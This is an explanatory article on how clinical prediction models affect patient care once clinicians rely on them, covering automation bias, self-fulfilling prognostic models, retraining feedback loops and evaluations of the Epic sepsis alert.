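# How predictive models change care once clinicians rely on them

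## From a model's score to a patient's outcome

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability of some event from information about a patient. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models estimate whether one will develop. Statisticians have long built these models with regression, and developers increasingly use machine learning, for example to find signs of a heart-rhythm disorder in an electrocardiogram that looks normal. Doctors and nurses see the result as a percentage, an alert, a box drawn on an image or, with language models, a few paragraphs of advice.

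Developers usually measure a predictive model's standalone accuracy by running it on patients whose outcomes they already know and counting how often its output is correct. But the model helps or harms patients through clinicians, who may treat, refer and examine people differently once they see its output. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, therefore treats the clinician and the system together as the unit to evaluate, since a model's accuracy doesn't show that its users become more accurate.

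Most published evidence is still about the model alone. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked up the research behind 173 radiology products certified for sale in Europe, up to March 2023. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier count, 57% measured standalone accuracy. About 24% examined effects on radiologists' judgements, treatment, patients' health or costs. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence. The team sorted the papers with a six-level scale that Fryback and Thornbury devised in 1991 for medical imaging, which runs from technical feasibility up to benefit for society. *Beyond Accuracy*, an article on infectious-disease tests, notes that each level of this scale is necessary but none is sufficient alone.

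### Scoring a model on its own

A classifier sorts cases into groups, here "flag" and "do not flag". Most medical classifiers first compute a patient's risk, then compare it with a threshold to choose the group. Here are ten invented patients, three of whom have the disease.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Has the disease | Flagged at a 20% threshold | Flagged at a 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
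| A | 90% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 70% | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 50% | no | yes | no |
| D | 30% | no | yes | no |
| E | 25% | yes | yes | no |
| F | 15% | no | no | no |
| G | 10% | no | no | no |
| H | 5% | no | no | no |
| I | 3% | no | no | no |
| J | 2% | no | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. At the 20% threshold, the model flags all three sick patients (sensitivity 100%) and does not flag five of the seven healthy ones (specificity 71%). Raising the threshold to 60% without changing the model lowers sensitivity to 67%, because the model no longer flags patient E, and raises specificity to 100%.

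Where to set the threshold for acting on a model's score is a medical question. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, usually with a threshold of 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. Clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

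Two other measures don't need a threshold. The AUC, or area under the curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 21 such pairs (three sick patients times seven healthy ones), and the sick patient has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the disease. Ten patients are too few to check calibration properly, but the risks in the table add up to 3.0 expected cases, which matches the three actual cases.

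A model can have good discrimination but poor calibration, or the reverse. Dividing every risk in the table by ten keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.90. But Patient A's risk falls to 9%, and at a 20% threshold the model flags nobody. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, which had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. They add that no particular AUC makes a model "useful", and that even good discrimination and good calibration together do not justify putting a model into practice.

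### The decision loop

A model's score affects a patient through a chain of steps, and the chain forms a loop because the last step supplies data for the first. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes most of this loop for intensive care: data become information, the information changes a decision, the decision leads to an action, and the action alters an outcome. For example, one of the paper's hypothetical tools predicts whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within the next 48 hours.

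First the software computes the score, which is the only step a standalone test covers. Then it shows the score, in this case as an alert whenever the risk passes 50%. Somebody has to notice the alert, which is far from certain on a ward full of alarms. Vinnakota and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue in which staff often ignore or override 70–80% of alerts. A clinician who notices the alert then has to believe it. A doctor who goes to the bedside and finds the patient looking well may reasonably decide the computer is wrong.

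Even if the doctor believes the prediction, it helps the patient only if the team can act on it. In the hypothetical case, the nurses already take vital signs every hour and the patient doesn't currently need more breathing support, so even a near-perfect prediction wouldn't change the patient's care. When there is a useful action, it takes staff, beds or appointment slots, which the service may lack. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of models for palliative care, accounts for this by basing the threshold on the number of alerts the service wants to handle.

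Finally, someone records the outcome, and developers later use those records to check or retrain the model. If the team acts early and the patient avoids the tube, the database shows a high-risk patient who never needed one. The prediction then looks like a false alarm, which is one way deployment can change a model's measured accuracy.

At each step from score to outcome, some patients who could benefit are missed. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review that applies the same kind of chain to shared health records, notes that progress from one stage to the next is never guaranteed and that its probability varies with the setting. As an invented example, suppose a model flags 90 of every 100 patients who will deteriorate. Staff notice 80% of the flags, believe 70% of those, have a useful response for 90% of the flags they believe, and have the capacity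 to carry it out in 80% of those cases. About 36 of the 100 patients get the response. Raising the model's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add about two patients, while raising the share of noticed flags that staff believe from 70% to 90% would add about ten. Even the figure of 36 overstates the tool's effect, because some of those patients would have received the same care without an alert.

### How reliance changes care

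Clinicians can also trust a model too much. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice, for example by dropping a correct diagnosis because the software suggested another. In an omission error, a clinician misses something because the software failed to flag it, such as a tumour left unmarked on a scan.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation and human-factors research of the 1990s, when computers were taking over more cockpit work. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in flight scenarios and described the bias as using automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A simpler experiment, which Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, shows the trade-off more clearly. Eighty students did a simulated flying task with 100 events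 that called for a response. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate.

Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7% of events overall, compared with 83.7% for those without it. On the six events that the aid missed, accuracy was 97% without the aid and 65% with it. (The report also gives an average of 2.44 misses out of six for students with the aid, which would put their accuracy nearer 59%.) When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They did this even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%.

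In a second experiment, Skitka tested some remedies for automation bias. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found the related problem of complacency, or not monitoring a machine closely enough, in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also occurs in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with drug-safety alerts, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

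Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means ignoring or discounting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* calls relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse." The same clinician can do both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A person's general trust in the tool is a poor indicator of this ability.

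Some effects build up slowly, such as deskilling, a decline in a clinician's unaided performance after using a tool. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes it from never-skilling, in which a trainee who always had the tool never acquires the skill, and from mis-skilling, in which the trainee absorbs the tool's errors. Pilots had this problem before clinicians did. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, recall the phrase "children of the magenta line", which a senior pilot coined for younger colleagues who could follow the computer's course on the display but lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. They describe such skill loss as predictable and reversible, provided that someone actively works against it, as aviation does through regular manual flying and compulsory simulator hours.

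A model can also change care when nobody misjudges its advice. Doctors outside cancer centres can use ADNEX to decide whom to refer to one, so the choice of threshold determines how many women with benign tumours are referred and how long other patients wait. These extra tests and referrals may be worthwhile, but the AUC does not measure them.

### The arithmetic of a team

Over-reliance and under-reliance pull in opposite directions, and a short formula gives the net result for a single decision. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the clinician's chance of ending right when the advice is right, and *w* that chance when the advice is wrong. Then:

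team accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*w*

Take a clinician who is right 80% of the time unaided, on easy and hard cases for the model alike, and two invented tools.

| | *a* | *r* | *w* | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 87.3% |
| Tool 2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 82.8% |

Teams using Tool 2 perform worse than teams using Tool 1, even though Tool 2 makes half as many errors and its users are better at resisting them. Over 1,000 cases, Tool 1's correct advice turns 108 wrong decisions into right ones and its bad advice turns 35 right decisions into wrong ones, a net gain of 73. Tool 2's advice corrects 38 decisions and spoils 10, a net gain of 28. The gain is smaller because Tool 2's users mostly ignore its advice, which is nearly always right. If they responded to Tool 2 as they do to Tool 1, the team's accuracy would reach 89.7%.

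*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of this formula, which assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, so the result depends on how they settle disagreements. To produce Tool 1's *r*, 60% of the clinicians who start out wrong and receive correct advice must change their minds, compared with only 20% for Tool 2's. Berger and colleagues estimated the real rates from ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. Four datasets were medical (skin lesions and colonoscopy), and the rest covered tasks such as spotting fake videos. When people were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. This behavior is considerably closer to that of Tool 2's users than Tool 1's.

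Getting people to follow advice more often may not help, because *r* and *w* tend to move in opposite directions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. With the most detailed display, people followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8% with the plainest, but they overrode incorrect advice only 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. They followed advice more often but were no better at telling good advice from bad. This still helped on balance because the AI was usually right, but it would not have helped with a poor one.

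The formula counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, and it leaves out what follows the decision, including the action, the queue and the outcome. But it does show which numbers a standalone test can't provide. Researchers can calculate *a* from an old dataset, but *r* and *w* describe what particular clinicians do with a particular display and workload, so researchers can measure them only when clinicians are using the model.

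Researchers usually need a randomised trial to find out whether a tool makes patients better off. These trials often use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, whether or not anyone used the tool. The result therefore reflects the effect of making the tool available, including when clinicians leave it switched off. The trials are also often cluster-randomised, meaning that they assign whole wards, practices or clinicians to the tool instead of individual patients. If patients were assigned individually, a doctor could learn something from the tool with one patient and apply it to another in the comparison group.

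## A survival model that stays accurate while it harms patients

Hospitals often adopt prognostic models without a randomised trial. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025), the usual justification is accuracy in validation studies. The paper proves that such accuracy is not enough, because a model's AUC can hold steady or even rise while more patients die after doctors start using it to choose treatments.

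In a hypothetical example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, and experts want it to treat fewer people because of the side effects. The centre decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival, for whom the side effects seem most justifiable. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the centre stops treating them.

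But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre has withdrawn the therapy from the patients it was helping and kept it for those who gain little. Survival in the fast-growing group gets worse, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and raises the model's AUC.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 patients in the fast-growing group and 70 in the slow-growing group survive one year, so a model fitted to these records predicts survival rates of 40% and 70%. If doctors then withhold radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, only 15 of every 100 patients in that group survive the year.

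| | Survived, everyone treated | Died, everyone treated | Survived, model in use | Died, model in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40 | 60 | 15 | 85 |
| Slow-growing | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Before the change, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which gives 9,900 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The survivor has the higher score in 4,200 pairs and the same score in 4,500. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.65. After the change, there are 9,775 pairs. The survivor has the higher score in 5,950 and the same score in 3,375, so the AUC rises to 0.78. Anyone tracking the AUC would see a clear improvement, although 25 more patients die.

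### Why the AUC can rise or fall

The proof uses a simple setting with one yes-or-no patient feature, one treatment and one yes-or-no outcome. Doctors treat a patient if the predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under this policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

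They also assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one and now treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for exactly one group, and the AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens in the direction the model predicted.

Now suppose the model predicts a good outcome, such as survival, and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely. Doctors treat only the group with the better prognosis. If they used to treat everyone, the group with the worse prognosis loses the treatment and its outcomes get worse. If they used to treat no one, the group with the better prognosis gains the treatment and its outcomes improve. The gap between the groups widens in both cases, but only the first change harms patients. This is true whatever the model's original AUC, so a very accurate model is no safer than a poor one.

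More often, doctors treat the patients at highest risk of a bad outcome, and then a successful model can appear to fail. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors then start treating the high-risk group early, which cuts its heart attacks to 15 and spares 25 people. Because the two groups' outcomes are now much more alike, the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, not far above guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might stop using it.

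In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned that the better a model and the treatments it guides work, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate.

To interpret a change in AUC, then, a hospital has to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and what doctors did before. van Amsterdam and colleagues list all the combinations:

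| Predicted outcome | Whom doctors treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (treat those likely to do well) | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good (treat those likely to do well) | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat those at high risk) | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat those at high risk) | No one | Harm | Benefit |

They offer the table for checking past harm when a hospital has already deployed a model without proper testing, not for evaluating new models. Care before a model is deployed seldom means treating every patient or none, and the proof doesn't cover models with many features. They also tested whether the harmful case needs unusual conditions by simulating a range of treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. It didn't, since harmful models appeared with moderate treatment effects, and in some settings the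 AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### What calibration adds

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have shown that something had changed, because the model predicted that 40 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 15 did. But in the heart-attack example, the model predicted 40 events in the high-risk group and there were 15, so the same 25-point error can occur whether patients do much worse than predicted or much better.

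The direction of the error shows whether patients did worse than expected, such as when fewer survive, or better, such as when fewer have heart attacks. But this is in effect a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment, so another new treatment or a general trend in survival could produce the same difference.

The paper's second result is that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. Its prediction for each group equals the group's outcome rate under both the old care and the new care, so the two rates must be the same. Either doctors are treating the group as they always did, or they changed the treatment and the change didn't affect the outcome rate.

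This depends on each group having its own score. A model with many features gives the same score to quite different patients, so harm to some could offset benefit to others and leave the model calibrated. "Useless" also refers only to the outcome the model predicts. If doctors stop giving a treatment that has no effect on survival, the survival predictions stay calibrated and patients avoid the side effects, which was the medical centre's aim.

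Monitoring accuracy can still show that a model no longer fits its patients. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) mentions a sepsis model that had to be switched off after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the data it received. But whether the AUC rises, falls or holds steady, it can't show whether patients are better or worse off. A high AUC may even mean that the model is picking up clinicians' own suspicions, as some sepsis models do.

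### Past treatment hidden in the data

Researchers knew by the 1990s that a model's predictions depend on how doctors treated the patients in its training data. The best-known example is a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma in the records did die less often, because doctors saw them as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment improved their survival. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had kept their death rate low.

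Most models have this problem to some degree. Developers usually train them on records that include people who had already received the treatment in question, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note in *Treatment Drop-in* that doctors who use the score to decide whether to start treatment implicitly take it as the patient's risk without treatment, which an ordinary model doesn't estimate.

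### Retraining on altered records

When a model's accuracy falls, the standard advice is to retrain it on recent records. In the radiotherapy example, retraining would replace the 40% prediction for fast-growing tumours with 15%. The new model would be perfectly calibrated, and the discrepancy that could have alerted someone to the 25 deaths would disappear.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how this could continue over several years. Its hypothetical hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model estimates a 9% chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After enough such deaths, the retrained model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved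 by then, but the hospital can't find out whether it would now save these patients.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a similar loop with a model that predicted death, using about 31,000 intensive-care records. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, the simulation changed the record to a death, as if doctors had believed the prediction and switched to palliative care. The researchers then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

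When the simulated doctors always believed the model, its false-positive rate (the share of survivors whom it flagged as likely to die) kept climbing from 20%. The AUC stayed stable because the order of the scores hardly changed as more people ended up above the threshold. Regular retraining was better than leaving the model alone when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

The feedback loop was weaker when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. The most effective fix was to exclude from the new training data every patient the model had flagged. Adam and colleagues also suggest watching for a sudden rise in sensitivity after deployment, since a model whose warnings cause deaths will appear to predict them better. Their study is, as they say, a worst-case analysis, because it assumes that every false alarm a doctor believes ends in a death.

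Vaid and colleagues mostly simulated the better case, in which a correct warning leads to treatment that saves the patient. As with the breathing-tube alerts, the success then looks like a false alarm in the records, which obscures the pattern the next model has to learn. In a simulation where only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, an intensive-care mortality model had an AUC of 0.74 after one round of retraining, compared with 0.82 if the warnings had no effect. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity was 27% instead of 44%.

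Using a tool that predicts kidney injury also made a mortality model trained later on the same patients' records less accurate, because preventing some injuries prevented some of the deaths that follow from them. If half of the correct kidney warnings worked, the mortality model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83.

The team tried adding a marker for patients whose care had changed because of a prediction and, separately, leaving those patients out. Each repair helped only partly. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected, since neither repair is possible without that information.

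### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

An ordinary model estimates how similar patients have usually fared. To decide whether to give a treatment, a doctor needs to know how the patient would fare with it and without it. Estimating both is called prediction under intervention. For the fast-growing tumours in the example, one-year survival is 40% with radiotherapy and 15% without. If it is 70% and 68% for the slow-growing ones, a doctor who compares the differences would give radiotherapy to the patients with fast-growing tumours, because it raises their survival by 25 percentage points rather than 2.

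But the medical centre couldn't have learned the 15% figure from its own records, because it had treated everyone. It would need a randomised trial, or records from places where some patients went untreated. Such records give a reliable estimate only if researchers have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors tended not to treat frail patients, and nobody recorded frailty, radiotherapy would look more effective than it is.

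*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the method for patients who have repeated check-ups, and applies it to heart disease and stroke using the records of 4 million people in the UK. The simplest approach is to take a drug's effect from trials and fix it in the model. This assumes that the drug works as well in the new population as it did in the trials, and it counts the drug's benefit twice at the second visit. If a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts medication and returns with a reading of 130, the model lowers the predicted risk once for the drug and again for the lower reading that the drug caused. The paper instead keeps using the 140, which assumes that the patient's untreated blood pressure would have stayed the same.

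They also extended the method to changes such as diet and exercise, for which most health records have no data. This requires a correct map of what causes what. It also assumes that any two interventions that lower blood pressure by the same amount have the same effect on risk through blood pressure. The final model was very well calibrated, but calibration only compares predictions with what happened to patients under the care they received, so it can't confirm what would have happened under different care.

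### Measuring accuracy when some patients were treated

Another remedy corrects the model's accuracy score without changing the model. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) aim to estimate what a model's AUC would be if nobody had received the intervention. Including treated patients distorts the result because the treatment changed their outcomes, and excluding them also distorts it because they were usually the patients at highest risk.

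Statisticians can often correct for this by giving extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. That works only if similar patients had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Many hospitals instead use a strict cut-off, for example by phoning every discharged patient whose readmission score is above 10. Every patient above the cut-off gets a call, so there are no untreated patients in that group to give extra weight to.

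Chen and colleagues therefore rely on trials that assign the intervention at random. The control group alone gives a fair estimate of the AUC, but that group may be small. Averaging in the treated group's AUC can make the worse of two models look better, because it penalises a model for giving high scores to patients whose outcome the intervention prevents. Their method reweights the treated patients to resemble a group that had no intervention, which requires good estimates of either each patient's untreated risk or how much the intervention changes it. In tests on synthetic and real data, this method picked the better model more reliably than the control group alone did.

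The heart-attack model's AUC fell because the model was working, and this correction could restore it. It wouldn't reveal the harm from the radiotherapy model. Without radiotherapy, survival would be 15% in one group and 68% in the other, so the corrected AUC would be high even though the model would still lead clinicians to treat the wrong patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test because it needs no assumptions about why doctors treated particular patients. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Quasi-experimental designs, which compare outcomes without randomising, are quicker but easier to get wrong.

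### Has this happened to real patients?

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described bias-amplifying feedback loops as "not yet observed in healthcare", although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. The evidence that a model can stay accurate while it harms patients still consists mainly of proofs, simulations and hypothetical patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. The two retraining studies used real hospital records but invented the doctors' responses.

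The closest real practice that van Amsterdam and colleagues mention is the use of the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The reasoning is the same as in the radiotherapy example, but the paper doesn't show that the score has harmed anyone, and it has done no harm if the treatment really is futile for those patients.

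A real case would also be hard to recognise. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors withdraw treatment because of a poor prognosis and the patient dies, the record looks the same whether or not treatment would have saved the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for patients doctors treated despite a poor prognosis, because their outcomes can show whether the prediction was too pessimistic. A hospital that strictly followed the model, as in the radiotherapy example, would have no such patients.

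## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It affects about 49 million people a year and kills about 11 million, according to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024). Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better the earlier they start. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. Doctors can't treat everyone who might have it, because antibiotics have side effects and overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

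A sepsis alert is meant to reduce delays in treatment. Software checks each patient's electronic record, often every 15 or 20 minutes, and shows a message to a nurse or doctor when the signs look bad enough. The nurse or doctor then has to see the patient and judge whether an infection is likely. If it is, the usual steps, together called a bundle, are a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a chemical that builds up when tissues lack oxygen), antibiotics and fluids. An alert can speed up the bundle only for patients whom nobody has started to treat.

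### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a regression formula that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives Epic's reported AUC as 0.76 to 0.83.

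In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own medical centre, where it had an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, or 67%. Of the patients it flagged, 843 (12%) had sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of these 843 patients, which left 183 whom an alert could have helped. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one of those 183.

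That many false alarms waste time and also cause alert fatigue, in which staff tend to start dismissing the useful alerts too. Under one earlier proposal, a sensible balance would be for 60% of alerts to be correct, far more than the Epic model achieved in Michigan.

### How clinicians' suspicions leak into a score

Another Michigan team asked whether the model's predictions added anything to what doctors already knew. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the model on 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and varied which predictions counted towards its score.

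| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure prediction. The middle row shows the usual test of such a model. But in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the formal criteria. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions from before the blood culture order, the AUC fell to 0.53. With only predictions from before any of the four orders, it was 0.47, no better than guessing, and a flagged patient was about as likely to develop sepsis as any other patient in the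 hospital.

(The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes the AUC of 0.62 as being correct 62% of the time, which is a different quantity. A program that never flagged anyone would be correct about 95% of these patients.)

A program that only checks whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture can appear accurate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. By the time those 50 meet the criteria for sepsis, doctors have ordered cultures for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950 patients. The program then has a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and an AUC of 0.85, but it flags only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. Before doctors order any cultures, the program gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5.

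The Epic model used more information than this, but its inputs included antibiotics. Clinicians' actions carry a lot of information. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published accuracy of models that used the full record.

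Ordinary checks for data leakage don't catch a sepsis model's reliance on blood culture orders. Leakage usually means that a model was tested with information that didn't exist yet at the time of the prediction, such as a code entered at discharge, but a blood culture order is already in the record when the model reads it. If a hospital expects the model to warn doctors who haven't suspected sepsis, however, there is no order to read. Yang and colleagues point out that such gaps may be most common where doctors are slow to recognise sepsis, which is where an alert would be most useful.

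Predicting sepsis earlier is harder, which explains part of the drop in the Epic model's AUC. When doctors first acted, a typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which is consistent with a dependence on orders, but the comparison suggests that more than half of that fall could come from having less data earlier.

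### The updated model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees instead of a regression formula, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, running silently on the same patients. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the patients with sepsis whom the new version flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

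So a sepsis model doesn't have to depend on doctors' suspicions as heavily as the first one did. But the definition of sepsis can also depend on those suspicions. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which count an infection only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody missed counts as not having it, so the test can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors overlook. Clinicians in these hospitals could also see the new alerts, which might have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that then made the alerts count as correct. Wong and colleagues looked for this effect and found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch.

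Dutta and colleagues avoided that second problem by hiding the new version's scores from clinicians while it ran on 198,494 encounters in nine Massachusetts hospitals. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, a much bigger drop than Wong and colleagues found.

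False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases in Massachusetts, staff would have to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis. At the four other health systems, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

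### What happened when staff saw the alerts

Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested whether the original model's alerts improved care in a Cleveland emergency department between August and December 2019. Their trial, described in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, randomised 598 patients. Clinicians saw the alerts for 285 patients, while the system silenced the alerts for the other 313 and only logged the time. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

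This seems to conflict with the Michigan results, which came from the same model. Tarabichi argues that a validation study measures how the model performs, when the important question is how a physician performs with it. The Cleveland alerts also went to pharmacists, who said they felt more involved in decisions as a result. An alert can speed up treatment without beating the doctor's own judgement if it gets a second person working on the antibiotics for a patient the doctor is already worried about.

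However, the trial took place in one department, and its 598 patients were too few to measure an effect on deaths. The same clinicians probably treated patients in both groups, which could have made the true difference look smaller. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the same model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics.

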